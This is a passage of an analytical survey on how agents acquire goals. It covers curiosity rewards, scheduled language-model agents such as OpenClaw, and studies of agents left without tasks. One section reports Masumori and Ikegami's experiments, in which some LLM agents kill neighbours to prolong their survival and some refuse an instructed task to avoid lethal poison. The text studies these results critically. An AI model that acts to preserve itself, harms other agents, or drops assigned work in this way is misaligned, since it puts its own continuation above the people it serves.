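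The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one also penalized thirst. However, agents rewarded too much for quenching their thirst didn't eat often enough.

The second experiment produced something like play. The grid held two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open the empty boxes, and they began eating at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based on hunger alone had to start learning at step 10,000.

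In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable. In an artificial agent, it means a reward that the agent computes internally, such as one for learning something, and that doesn't depend on an outside task. Singh and colleagues admit that the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is hard to draw, since animals generate all their reward signals internally, including those for food.

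Their result is good evidence that an agent can serve a purpose better when its reward doesn't simply copy that purpose. But it comes from a world small enough for them to search the reward functions exhaustively. They also wrote the fitness function themselves, so the purpose was set in advance. The winning reward is fixed for the agent's life, so it would still reward the agent for opening boxes even if they permanently stopped holding food.

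### From motivations to goals

An agent with a reward function doesn't necessarily represent any goals. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, describe agents that do, and ask where those goals come from. They sort everything into objects, agents and autonomous agents, each a subset of the one before. An object has features and can take part in actions. It becomes an agent when it serves a goal, so a cup is an agent only while someone is using it, for example to hold coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals.

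A goal describes a state of the world, whereas a motivation can give rise to goals without describing any particular state itself. Greed, for example, can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno's main example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally sets itself the goal of fitting tyres to cars. When its power runs low, hunger can replace the current goal with recharging, and when it is close to overheating, self-preservation can generate the goal of pausing. They count the robot as autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

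This test is stricter than Franklin and Graesser's, which the agent who always obeys George could pass. It is less strict than it looks, however, because the robot's motivation for achievement consists of fitting tyres. Whoever defined that motivation gave the robot the factory's purpose as a source of goals instead of as a goal. Luck and d'Inverno also acknowledge that they don't explain how a motivation generates a goal.

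Timothy Norman and Derek Long worked on that step at about the same time. In *Goal creation in motivated agents* (1995), they describe an agent directed by motives instead of a list of top-level goals. It creates goals both in reaction to situations and in anticipation of them. In *Alarms*, they distinguish two ways for a goal to arise. In the first, a small monitoring routine detects an event, such as a customer's order, and the agent decides whether the event calls for a goal. The agent deletes the goal once it has filled the order. In the second, a goal returns automatically, without reasoning, as when a warehouse agent restocks an item every Thursday. The pressure behind a recurring goal builds up like a drive, but it can depend on the time since the agent last met the goal instead of on a gauge.

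An agent that keeps creating goals soon has too many to think about. Norman and Long therefore attach an "alarm" to each goal, a measure of intensity that rises as the time to act approaches. The agent considers a goal only when its intensity reaches a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy.

Suppose a client writes to the translation bureau on Monday asking for a quote by noon on Thursday. The mail program decides to provide one and expects the work to take two hours, so the intensity should peak at 10 a.m. on Thursday. There is no point in starting before 10 a.m. on Wednesday, when the translators' new rates arrive. If the intensity rises steadily from 2 to 8 over those 24 hours and the threshold is 5, the program considers the quote at 10 p.m. on Wednesday. On a busy day, with a threshold of 7, it waits until 6 a.m. on Thursday. If the threshold stays above 8, the client never gets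 a quote.

The height of the peak depends on how important the goal is. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, multiplies importance by timeliness to get a goal's intensity. In an invented example, filling an order that isn't due for hours might have an importance of 9 and a timeliness of 0.1, which gives an intensity of 0.9. Tidying a storeroom, with an importance of 2 and a timeliness of 0.8, has an intensity of 1.6, so the agent tidies first. Once a goal's intensity passes the threshold, the agent checks whether the conditions that led to the goal still hold. It then acts on the goal, deletes it or puts it off.

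Unexpected events can change the order. A goal's alarm gets a temporary boost when the agent has a chance to meet the goal immediately, or when something threatens the goal, such as a failed plan.

Norman and Long tested the alarms on a simulated warehouse agent. The design is a plausible way to decide when an agent should attend to its own goals. But somebody has to write the routines that recognise an order or an empty shelf, so the agent can only create new goals of the kinds that people have provided for.

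### Curiosity as progress in learning

Curiosity can lead an agent to activities that its designer never listed. According to Barto, Singh and Lewis, Jürgen Schmidhuber began this line of work in the early 1990s, when he introduced ways of imitating curiosity with reinforcement learning. The agent predicts the results of its actions and derives a reward from the difference between the prediction and what happens.

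The obvious version rewards the agent for its prediction errors, on the grounds that a surprised agent has something to learn. A better version rewards learning progress, meaning a reduction in those errors. The two can lead to very different behaviour. In this invented example, a cleaning robot tries three activities, and its prediction error is measured from 0 (always right) to 1 (always wrong).

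| Activity | Error at first | Error later | Reward for progress | Reward for raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pushing against a wall | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Watching leaves blow past the window | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

A robot that seeks progress pushes the ball because its predictions improve only there. It has nothing left to learn from the wall, and it can't learn from the leaves because its sensors give it no way to predict their movements. A robot that seeks raw error would keep watching the leaves. Once the progress-seeking robot can predict the ball almost perfectly, the reward for pushing it also falls towards zero, and the robot tries something else.

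The robot has to measure progress separately for each activity. If it compared its latest error with the previous one, turning from the leaves to the wall would look like an improvement of 0.85, although it had learned nothing. It also needs to average its errors over many attempts. If the error for the leaves varies between 0.85 and 0.95, comparing single readings will sometimes show progress of 0.10 where there is none. But averaging over more attempts makes the robot slower to detect that it has stopped learning.

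Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, present a mechanism called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. With Andrew Whyte, they tested it on a real robot in *The Playground Experiment*. The robot had no task, only a play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. It concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. Its activities became more complex over time, in a sequence nobody had constructed by hand.

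*Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) applies the same idea to children, proposing that they might discover communication by exploring and playing. In the experiment, a robot was again motivated to make progress in learning, and its surroundings included objects that communicated and objects that didn't.

These experiments support the claim that curiosity can put activities in a sensible order without a curriculum. They provide less evidence that a curious robot will learn anything its owner wants it to. The designers limit what the robot can become curious about by deciding what it can sense, which movements it can make and what it tries to predict. Within those limits, a curious cleaning robot is as likely to learn to handle the ball as to clean the carpet.

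A designer can combine curiosity with the owner's task by multiplying the curiosity reward by a weight and adding it to the task reward. Suppose cleaning a patch of floor earns a task reward of 0.10 and pushing the ball earns a curiosity reward of 0.20 for progress. At a weight of 1, the robot pushes the ball. At a weight of 0.25, the reward for pushing the ball falls to 0.05, so the robot cleans, and it turns to the ball only when cleaning would earn less than 0.05.

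### Inventing goals and practising them

Curiosity about predictions leads an agent to activities but doesn't give it anything to accomplish. Some agents also set their own goals and practise reaching them. Researchers call these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal".

A cleaning robot of this kind would need a way to represent possible situations, such as "the ball is on the rug" or "the door is closed", and a test for whether each one holds. It generates a goal, perhaps by varying a situation it has already seen. It then tries to reach the goal and uses the test result as its reward. The learned controller takes the goal as an input, so practice with one goal can help with others. If the robot tries to move the ball into the corner but it rolls onto the rug, the robot can still use the attempt as an example of how to get a ball onto a rug.

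Learning progress can also guide the choice of goal. If the robot's success with the door has risen from 20 to 50 per cent while its success with the ball has stayed at 95, it should practise with the door. The robot gives little attention to a goal that always fails because, as with the leaves at the window, it makes no progress.

An agent that forms its own goals can represent a goal that no one gave it and compute its own reward for reaching it. It may never have met a person who wanted that goal. The designer still provides the language the agent uses to describe situations and the rule it uses to choose among them. For example, a robot that can't represent "the dog is frightened" won't adopt that as a goal or try to avoid it.

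### Control without a reward

Shkolnikov removed the reward and the represented goal, and kept only selection. In his simulation, published as a preprint in September 2026, a "bacteria bot" moves around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. In the versions that use sensors, its controller has only twenty adjustable numbers. It receives no score and no instruction to approach the food.

Each controller occupies the body for a limited time, set by an internal clock that runs twenty times more slowly near the food. When the time runs out, the program picks one of the controllers still alive, copies it with small random changes and puts the copy in charge of the same body, which keeps its position and momentum. Controllers that keep the body near food last longer, so they have more chances to be copied.

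Shkolnikov ran 2,048 such lineages side by side for 100 controller lifetimes and repeated each condition three times from different random starting points, or seeds. The main measure, occupancy, is the share of the last twenty lifetimes spent close enough to the food to slow the clock.

A separate, weak guidance signal already pulled the body towards an estimate of the food's position, and Shkolnikov expected the controllers in the first of three worlds to improve on this by steering with their sensors. Instead, selection produced a nearly constant backward push. The push kept the body below the speed at which its heading changes, so it kept facing the same way. Together, the push and the guidance signal left the body just inside the feeding area. A constant push that used no sensor readings produced the same gain.

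The paper later attributes this outcome to the push prolonging survival more effectively than steering would have. That doesn't fit its finding that a hand-built steering controller did better in the same world. The more likely explanation, which the paper also gives, is that random changes could produce the push more easily.

Shkolnikov then redesigned the task so that a constant push wouldn't be enough. In this second world, the food moved and the guidance signal relied on an outdated estimate. Occupancy began at 0.034. The best constant push reached 0.405, and a hand-built controller with sensors reached 0.674. The selected populations beat both in all three runs, at 0.684, 0.740 and 0.856, though the lowest was barely ahead of the hand-built controller. Performance fell sharply when Shkolnikov removed the input for the food's direction, so the controllers had come to depend on it.

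In the third world, he swapped left and right in that input halfway through. Populations that could no longer change kept steering the wrong way, and their occupancy fell below 1 per cent. Populations that kept mutating and inherited the size of their mutations recovered to above 0.405 in all three runs. Recovery was unreliable when mutation sizes were fixed. One setting stayed near zero every time, and another reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048.

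He also moved the food from one source to another without changing the sensors. Populations that were still adapting reached occupancies of 0.802, 0.540 and 0.715, compared with 0.433, 0.173 and 0.198 for frozen populations.

Shkolnikov concludes that useful control can emerge in a controller that is given no "task-specific behavioral objective". He concedes that survival supplies a fitness criterion for the population, and that criterion is very close to a task. A controller's clock runs at one-twentieth of its normal speed near the food, so a controller that spends a share q of its time there lives 1/(1 − 0.95q) times as long as it would away from the food. With an occupancy (q) of 0.034 it lives about 1.03 times as long, and with 0.856 about 5.4 times as long. Selection therefore favours high occupancy, which is also the paper's measure of success.

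One of the paper's control experiments supports this reading. When Shkolnikov made a controller's lifespan independent of food but kept mutation, the populations stayed below the constant-push baseline. The guidance signal contains another objective, since it pulls the body towards where the food is supposed to be, although the controller never receives it as a learning signal.

The claim is true in the narrow sense that no controller receives or represents an objective, but that doesn't mean the system as a whole had none. Much as Singh and colleagues chose eating as the measure of fitness, Shkolnikov chose staying near food as the condition for survival and left only the means open. The backward push shows how wide a range of means that can allow.

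The evidence is also thin. The work is a preprint by a single author, with one simulated body and one kind of condition for survival. Shkolnikov acknowledges that the effective sample is three runs, not 2,048 lineages, because lineages in the same run share a world and a random starting point. All the adaptation took place in the population, and no individual controller learned during its life. He proposes coupling a larger drive of this kind to a language model, which would work out how to do whatever the drive favoured, but he hasn't built or tested that system.

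## Giving a language-model agent an agenda

A language-model agent can start work after one sentence of instruction, whereas Shkolnikov's bacteria bot went through many generations of controllers before it did anything useful. The agent can start so quickly because its model has already learned from text how people behave in a given job. If the manager of the translation bureau begins her mail program's instructions with "You are my secretary", the program will probably acknowledge enquiries, suggest dates and apologise for delays, even though she wrote no rules for these tasks.

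Six parts determine what a language-model agent tries to do: the model, the standing instructions, the trigger that starts a run, the memory files, the tools, and the rule that ends the run. The manager can change the last five without retraining the model.

### One morning's mail

Suppose a timer starts the mail program at six on a Wednesday morning, while the manager is asleep. The harness builds a prompt from three texts. The standing instructions describe a secretary's duties, rule out meetings on Fridays and require approval for contracts. The memory file, which the program wrote on earlier runs, includes the line "Publisher is back from her trip, offer her a new time". The third is the timer's message, "Deal with the new mail".

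The model responds with a request to list the unread messages. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt: an enquiry about translating a manual, a newsletter, and a client's request to meet on Friday. Over the next few steps, the model looks up the bureau's rates, sends a quote, files the newsletter, offers the client Thursday instead, and proposes a time to the publisher. It also sends an apology to the first client, whose message has gone unanswered since Monday.

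The instructions led the model to refuse Friday, and the memory file led it to message the publisher. The apology came from training, since nobody had asked for one. Before it finishes, the model adds a line to the memory file: "Quote sent for manual, ask again next week if no answer". It then replies without requesting a tool, and the harness ends the run. In a later run, the model will read that line and write to the client.

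Changing any one part would change what the program pursues. If incoming messages, rather than a timer, started each run, the program would work on whatever the latest sender wanted, and a client who had gone quiet would never trigger a run. Without calendar access, it could write about meetings but not book them. If the harness responded to every final reply with "Is there anything else to do?", the model would look for more work and might reorganise folders the manager liked as they were.

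### Agents that run all day

Two programs from 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made this kind of loop popular. A user typed in an objective, and the software repeatedly fed a language model's output back to it so that the model could plan and carry out the next step. The programs ran without a person prompting each step, but someone still had to start them and give them the objective.

Current agents can start themselves on a schedule. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps its instructions and memory in ordinary text files. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, one file holds the agent's personality and rules of behaviour, another the facts it has learned about its owner, and a third long-term memories condensed from daily notes. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes a further file of operating instructions, which the software loads at the start of every session. An owner can therefore change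 much of the agent's agenda by editing these files, and so can the agent if it has permission to write to them.

In earlier versions of OpenClaw, a "heartbeat" woke the agent every 30 minutes by default. If nothing needed attention, the model answered with a code word, and OpenClaw discarded the answer unless it contained more than 300 other characters. Ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced the heartbeat, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. First-time setup now creates one job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the owner by direct message. The owner can limit it to certain hours, edit its prompt or delete it permanently.

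Each job can have a private page of notes, which the agent may read and update during a run. If the page exists but the owner has left it empty, the default check skips that run. If no page exists, the check still runs, so the model may run 48 times a day with a general request to look for anything that matters. The model can end a check without sending a message, and OpenClaw doesn't count this as a failure.

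*Heartbeat migration* concerns when an agent runs. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* covers what the agent may do, and its example is close to the bureau's program. In it, a standing order puts the agent in charge of daily inbox triage, and a separate job starts the agent at eight on weekday mornings. According to OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide*, the software can also start a run when email arrives, but only for approved senders. That restriction would keep strangers from triggering the bureau's program, but it would also prevent new clients from doing so.

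The guide also records that OpenClaw's developers removed a feature that inferred follow-ups and stored them as "commitments". This gives the owner more control, because she now has to create a job with a schedule and instructions if she wants a reminder. The mail program's note about asking again next week is the kind of follow-up that the feature inferred, although an agent with a memory file can still write such a note there.

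Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a feature similar to OpenClaw's, in which a schedule, another program or an event in a code repository can trigger a saved prompt. These routines run on Anthropic's servers, so they continue when the owner's laptop is closed.

### Runs without a task

An agent that wakes every half hour will often find nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, studied an extreme version of this. He gave six models from four companies a prompt that included "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles. After each cycle, the harness immediately restarted the model with its full history and a note it had written to itself. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but they couldn't run code or browse the web.

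The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which ants leave repellent as well as attractive trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reading the code, which it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its own notes. In the other seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

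The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. If the patterns had been distributed at random among the 18 runs, each model would have had a 9 per cent chance of showing the same pattern three times, but three of the six models did. Part of this consistency may come from the low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Szeider kept it between 0 and 0.2, so runs of the same model were not fully independent. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed all three patterns.

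The operator also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to explore. Although Szeider's agents had no assigned task, the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore.

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave more explicit directions to a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They prompted the agent to be curious and, if the user supplied no task, to propose one, solve it and store a summary for later runs. The agent could list, read and write files, including its own source code.

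The agent was good at solving the tasks it set itself but bad at choosing them. Over repeated runs it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to its training, since the tasks are common programming exercises. The agent explored its directory only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often kept reading the same files.

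The agent's memory strongly affected which tasks it chose. When it failed to record a finished task, or recorded the result without the task, it often set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when the prompt told it to store the task, the action and the outcome together. It also adjusted its choices when a user asked for something newer, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off. These are qualitative observations, without counts, from one small model. They suggest checking what the bureau's mail program records. If it records "quote sent" without naming the client, it may send the same quote again tomorrow.

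### Thirteen agents on an island

In the most detailed study of this question, *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave the programming agent Claude Code control of a body on a simulated island. The island had raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position and shape of every object as text, and it could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. It had no score to raise or task to finish.

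Thirteen copies of the agent, all using Claude Opus 4.7, began from the same state and ran for thirty hours each. Every hour the harness cleared the conversation and put the objects back. Only the agent's files remained, chiefly a diary of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. A persona file modelled on OpenClaw's described the agent as curious and easily bored. The model often ended its turn, and each time the harness sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

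The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew figures on the ground with cubes, and invented sports. One spelled its name, set up cubes as bowling pins and later laid out constellations. Another spent 25 consecutive sessions drawing, and checked its list of earlier figures each time to avoid repeating one. Eight agents reached the top of the Spire, between hour 2 and hour 30. Cloos and colleagues identify four signs of play in this behaviour: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals the agent readily changes. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

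Cloos and colleagues then used four tasks to test whether the agents had learned anything useful. They compared the thirteen agents with thirteen copies whose memory files contained only the original templates. Each agent had one hour per task in a fresh copy of the island.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
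| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Every tower was taller than 4 blocks |

Both groups used the same model, so the difference came from the notes. The comparison shows that notes from unassigned activities can help with tasks assigned later. It doesn't establish that play is a good way to learn, because no third group spent thirty hours practising assigned tasks or following a fixed programme of exploration.

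The researchers got more specific evidence by editing the notes. The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more. When they erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Another agent had learned to throw a block in the middle of a jump, which adds the jump's speed to the throw. Without its notes on this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it put more objects there in the separate task, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand.

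The researchers didn't know that their island allowed the jumping throw, because the programming agent they used to write the simulation had added the effect without being asked. At least six of the thirteen agents found it.

The notes could also do harm. One agent had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers grew taller after the researchers deleted this false claim. Another had marked as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing. Because of this note, it did not try, and it never got onto a platform in thirty hours or in the tests. A third counted juggling two blocks for ten cycles as an achievement and built a monument to it. When it later ran fifty cycles in 2.4 seconds, less time than the 2.6 seconds or so a single throw takes to come down, it realised that it had been catching most of the blocks before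 they left its reach.

The edits involved only three agents, with five one-hour trials of each version on each task. They are good evidence of what those particular files did, but weaker evidence of how often false notes do damage. The mail program could easily make the same kind of mistake. If it noted after one unanswered message that a client never reads email, it might stop writing to him and so have no way to learn that the note was wrong.

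Five more agents ran without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt. They took up about the same range of activities as the original thirteen, so instructions to be curious weren't necessary, at least for this model. But the five kept the memory templates, which include instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. Those instructions could prompt a good deal of experimenting. The five also still received the automatic request not to stop.

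Ten agents using other models, five on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, took up far fewer activities on the island even though they had the full persona file. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Each model ran in its own company's programming agent, so the difference may come from that software as well as from the model.

In a comparison of three Claude models over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. These totals are sums of the scores a language model gave to separate episodes, so an agent that gets more done in ten hours will score higher even if it has no greater tendency to play.

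### A world with hunger and killing in it

To test whether an agent will protect itself, researchers have to expose it to danger. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a 30-by-30 grid where staying still used 1 unit of energy per step, moving used 2, and an agent that ran out died. Food gave 50 units. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to stay alive.

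When food was plentiful and attacks weren't allowed, agents using GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an inner drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that the published prompt lists "reproduce" as one of six possible actions at every step. An agent that picked at random would also reproduce soon after it became able to. The paper compares the agents' movements with a random walk but doesn't make a similar comparison for reproduction.

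In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent could extend its life by at most 20 steps by killing the other. In a separate test, the prompt told an agent to collect treasure to the north, either by a safe path or across poison described as lethal. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model's agents behaved as described.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, poison |
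|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

The "game" condition added one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game", and GPT-4o attacked less often. Masumori and Ikegami infer that its earlier aggression may have been a genuine survival instinct. But because one sentence removed most of the aggression, it looks more like a response to how the prompt describes the situation. The percentages and standard deviations also suggest a small sample of six trials per condition, in which GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect, a difference that large would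 still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

The paper also claims that larger models are more aggressive. The table doesn't support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked and the two Gemini models attacked equally often. Few results could have contradicted the paper's broader conclusion that every model showed survival-oriented behaviour, because it counts attacking, sharing and reproducing as survival strategies.

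The poison test addresses the question more directly, because the agent had something to lose by protecting itself. Three models went from full compliance to 33 per cent. An agent might refuse to cross because it avoids death, or because a dead agent can't collect treasure. In the second case, staying alive is an instrumental subgoal, meaning one that is useful for many different goals. Even the agents that always complied got only about 7 squares north in the poison condition, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. If the poison killed them on the way, an agent that stopped at the edge lost nothing by doing so.

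### Prompt, training, harness or preference

These studies suggest four explanations for what an agent does without a task: its prompt encourages the behaviour, the model learned the pattern from its training data, the harness forces the agent to continue, or the model has stable preferences. More than one can be true.

The evidence about prompts is the most direct because two of the studies changed the prompt and kept the same model. Removing the persona file made no clear difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour on the island, while one sentence about a game may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour a great deal. Nachkov and colleagues found that wording strongly affected a small model. But no version of these prompts was neutral. Even the shortest island prompt came with memory templates, and the island had a Spire, a ring and a stack of blocks, which suggest climbing, hoops and towers. Masumori and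 Ikegami tried a few other words for killing and found similar behaviour, but every version mentioned attacking, and the published prompt included a question at each step about whom the agent wanted to attack.

Training must explain some of the results, because Szeider gave different models nearly the same setup and they behaved differently. The bowling, the constellations and the leap-year checkers also look like things learned from human text. Cloos and colleagues argue that replaying memorised examples can't be the full explanation, because the agents learned facts about an island that didn't exist when the model was trained. Their argument holds for the jumping throw, but it doesn't show that the choice of activities came from anything other than training. None of the studies changed a model's training or searched its training data, so their results can't show which texts a behaviour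 came from.

The harness is the least tested explanation and probably an underrated one, because many of these agents might have stopped if it had not kept them going. Szeider's agents restarted automatically after every cycle, and Masumori and Ikegami's had to choose an action at every step. On the island, the model often ended its turn by itself. Before the researchers introduced hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even in the final version, when one agent was asked to continue, it replied several times with only a full stop.

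Forcing an agent to continue can also lead it to discoveries. In one of the later tests, an agent without notes built two five-block towers and reported that it had reached the maximum. It then explored, apparently because the harness prevented it from finishing. It set itself "a fun challenge" of fetching the rock, noticed that a new block had appeared, worked out why, and ended with five towers.

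A stable preference should survive changes of wording and surroundings, and an agent should be willing to give something up for it. Szeider's results are consistent with preferences, but he used only one prompt and one set of tools. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy when it had only a memory and an operator to talk to, whereas Opus 4.7 built towers when it had blocks on an island. The difference could come from the model version or the environment, and nobody has tested the same version in both environments. Apart from the poison test, which has another explanation, none of the studies required an agent to give up anything for what it seemed to prefer.

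A better experiment would run the same model on a timer, as OpenClaw does, accept "nothing to do" as a complete answer, and count how often the model gives that answer under prompts with different wording. The manager could run a small version by starting her mail program on an empty inbox twenty times. She would have to repeat the test whenever she switched models, because the same instructions can produce different agendas in different models.

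## Working out how actions change what the agent senses next

If the mail program starts its first test run with an empty inbox and writes to old clients, their answers will be in the inbox for the second run. The program will then face a different situation, which it partly created.

Franklin and Graesser exclude a payroll program from their definition of an agent because what it prints this month normally has no effect on what it reads next month. They would probably count a spelling checker that corrects words while someone types, because each correction changes the text it checks next. Anyone who builds an agent has to work out these effects in advance, since an agent can respond sensibly to each reading and still do badly over a series of them.

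### Corrections that overshoot

Suppose a unit that can heat and cool a room has a target of 20 degrees. At each step it reads the temperature T and changes it by a fraction k of the error:

T(next) = T + k × (20 − T)

The room starts at 16 degrees.

| k | First three readings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18, 19, 19.5 | The temperature approaches 20 from below |
| 1 | 20, 20, 20 | One correction is enough |
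| 1.5 | 22, 19, 20.5 | It overshoots, but by less each time |
| 2 | 24, 16, 24 | It swings between two values for ever |
| 2.5 | 26, 11, 33.5 | It overshoots by more each time |

Each correction removes k times the error, leaving (1 − k) times the error. After n steps, the original error of 4 degrees has become 4 × (1 − k)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero only if 1 − k is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 0 and 2. If k is 2.5, each error is one and a half times as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction.

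A delay narrows the safe range. If the unit acts on the reading from one step earlier, k has to stay below 1. At 1.5, which was safe before, the temperature runs 22, 28, 25, 13, 5.5, and the swings keep growing. The unit keeps heating an already warm room because the reading it uses doesn't yet reflect its last correction.

The translation bureau could have the same problem if its mail program booked freelance translators whenever work piled up. If a translator takes a week to start, the program detects the same backlog every morning and books more people. Booking fewer people at a time would help. It would also help to subtract the work that existing bookings will cover from the backlog, so the program books only for what remains.

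### Controlling the reading

An air conditioner regulates its sensor's reading, so it regulates the room's temperature only as long as the sensor is accurate. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the lamp's heat will make the air conditioner cool a room that is already cold.

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the control theorist William Powers argued that living things in general work this way, varying their actions to keep their perceptions close to values set inside them. For example, when a robot following a wall crosses thick carpet, one wheel drags and the robot drives it harder. The motor commands change constantly while the sensed distance to the wall stays the same. An observer learns more about what the robot is doing from the steady distance than from the commands.

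One objection is that a perception can stay at its set value while the need behind it goes unmet, as with the lamp or an animal's taste for saccharin. Powers's defenders could reply that a better agent would control more perceptions, such as readings from a second thermometer across the room. This makes the failure less likely, but a lamp beside each thermometer would still cause it. Powers's view describes the mechanism well, but a designer needs some other way to decide which perceptions are worth controlling.

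### Actions that make a problem easier

Sometimes an agent changes what it senses because the new view is easier to work with. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent physically closer to its goal. An epistemic action instead reduces how much the agent has to remember, how many steps it has to compute, or how likely it is to make a mistake. People do this when they leave a key in a shoe as a reminder, or sort the nuts and bolts before assembling a shelf.

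Kirsh and Maglio studied the video game Tetris, in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill complete rows. A shape drops one square every 100 to 200 milliseconds, so good players should avoid wasted keystrokes. If players chose a place first and then turned the shape to fit, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Players turned every type of shape more often than this approach would require.

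The turns also began too early to be part of a finished plan. Many came 400 to 600 milliseconds after a shape appeared, and a few came within 100 milliseconds, before the whole shape was on the screen. Hasty guesses are a poor explanation, because a wrong guess takes 75 to 750 milliseconds to correct and even experts made the extra turns.

Turning a shape early brings its hidden squares into view, so the player sees the complete shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players were more likely to turn a partly hidden shape when neither its visible squares nor its column identified it. When the column alone was enough to identify the shape, they turned it no more often than a shape that was already obvious. None of them reported noticing that shapes start in different columns. This pattern is hard to explain unless the early turns served to gain information.

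The evidence about later turns is weaker. A keystroke can turn a shape by 90 degrees in about 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Their estimate comes from a pilot test of three players and appears to include the time they needed to look at two shapes and press a button, so the imagined turn itself may be considerably faster.

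An action can also serve both purposes at once, so an observer can't always classify it, but the distinction still matters for design. A planner that records only physical positions registers no change when a player moves a shape left and then back again, although the player may have learned where it fits. Kirsh and Maglio therefore propose that planners represent what the agent knows as well as where things are. A cleaning robot that turns on the spot ends up where it started, but it may have detected the direction of its dock. If its designer penalised every movement that picked up no dust, the robot would learn to avoid movements that only gather information.

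### Keeping the surroundings predictable

Turning a Tetris shape helps only with that shape, but an agent that stays in one place for months can also arrange its surroundings so that later situations resemble earlier ones. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, examined what it would mean for an agent to impose this kind of order to improve its learning. He outlined several types of stability, strategies for increasing each, and the trade-offs involved.

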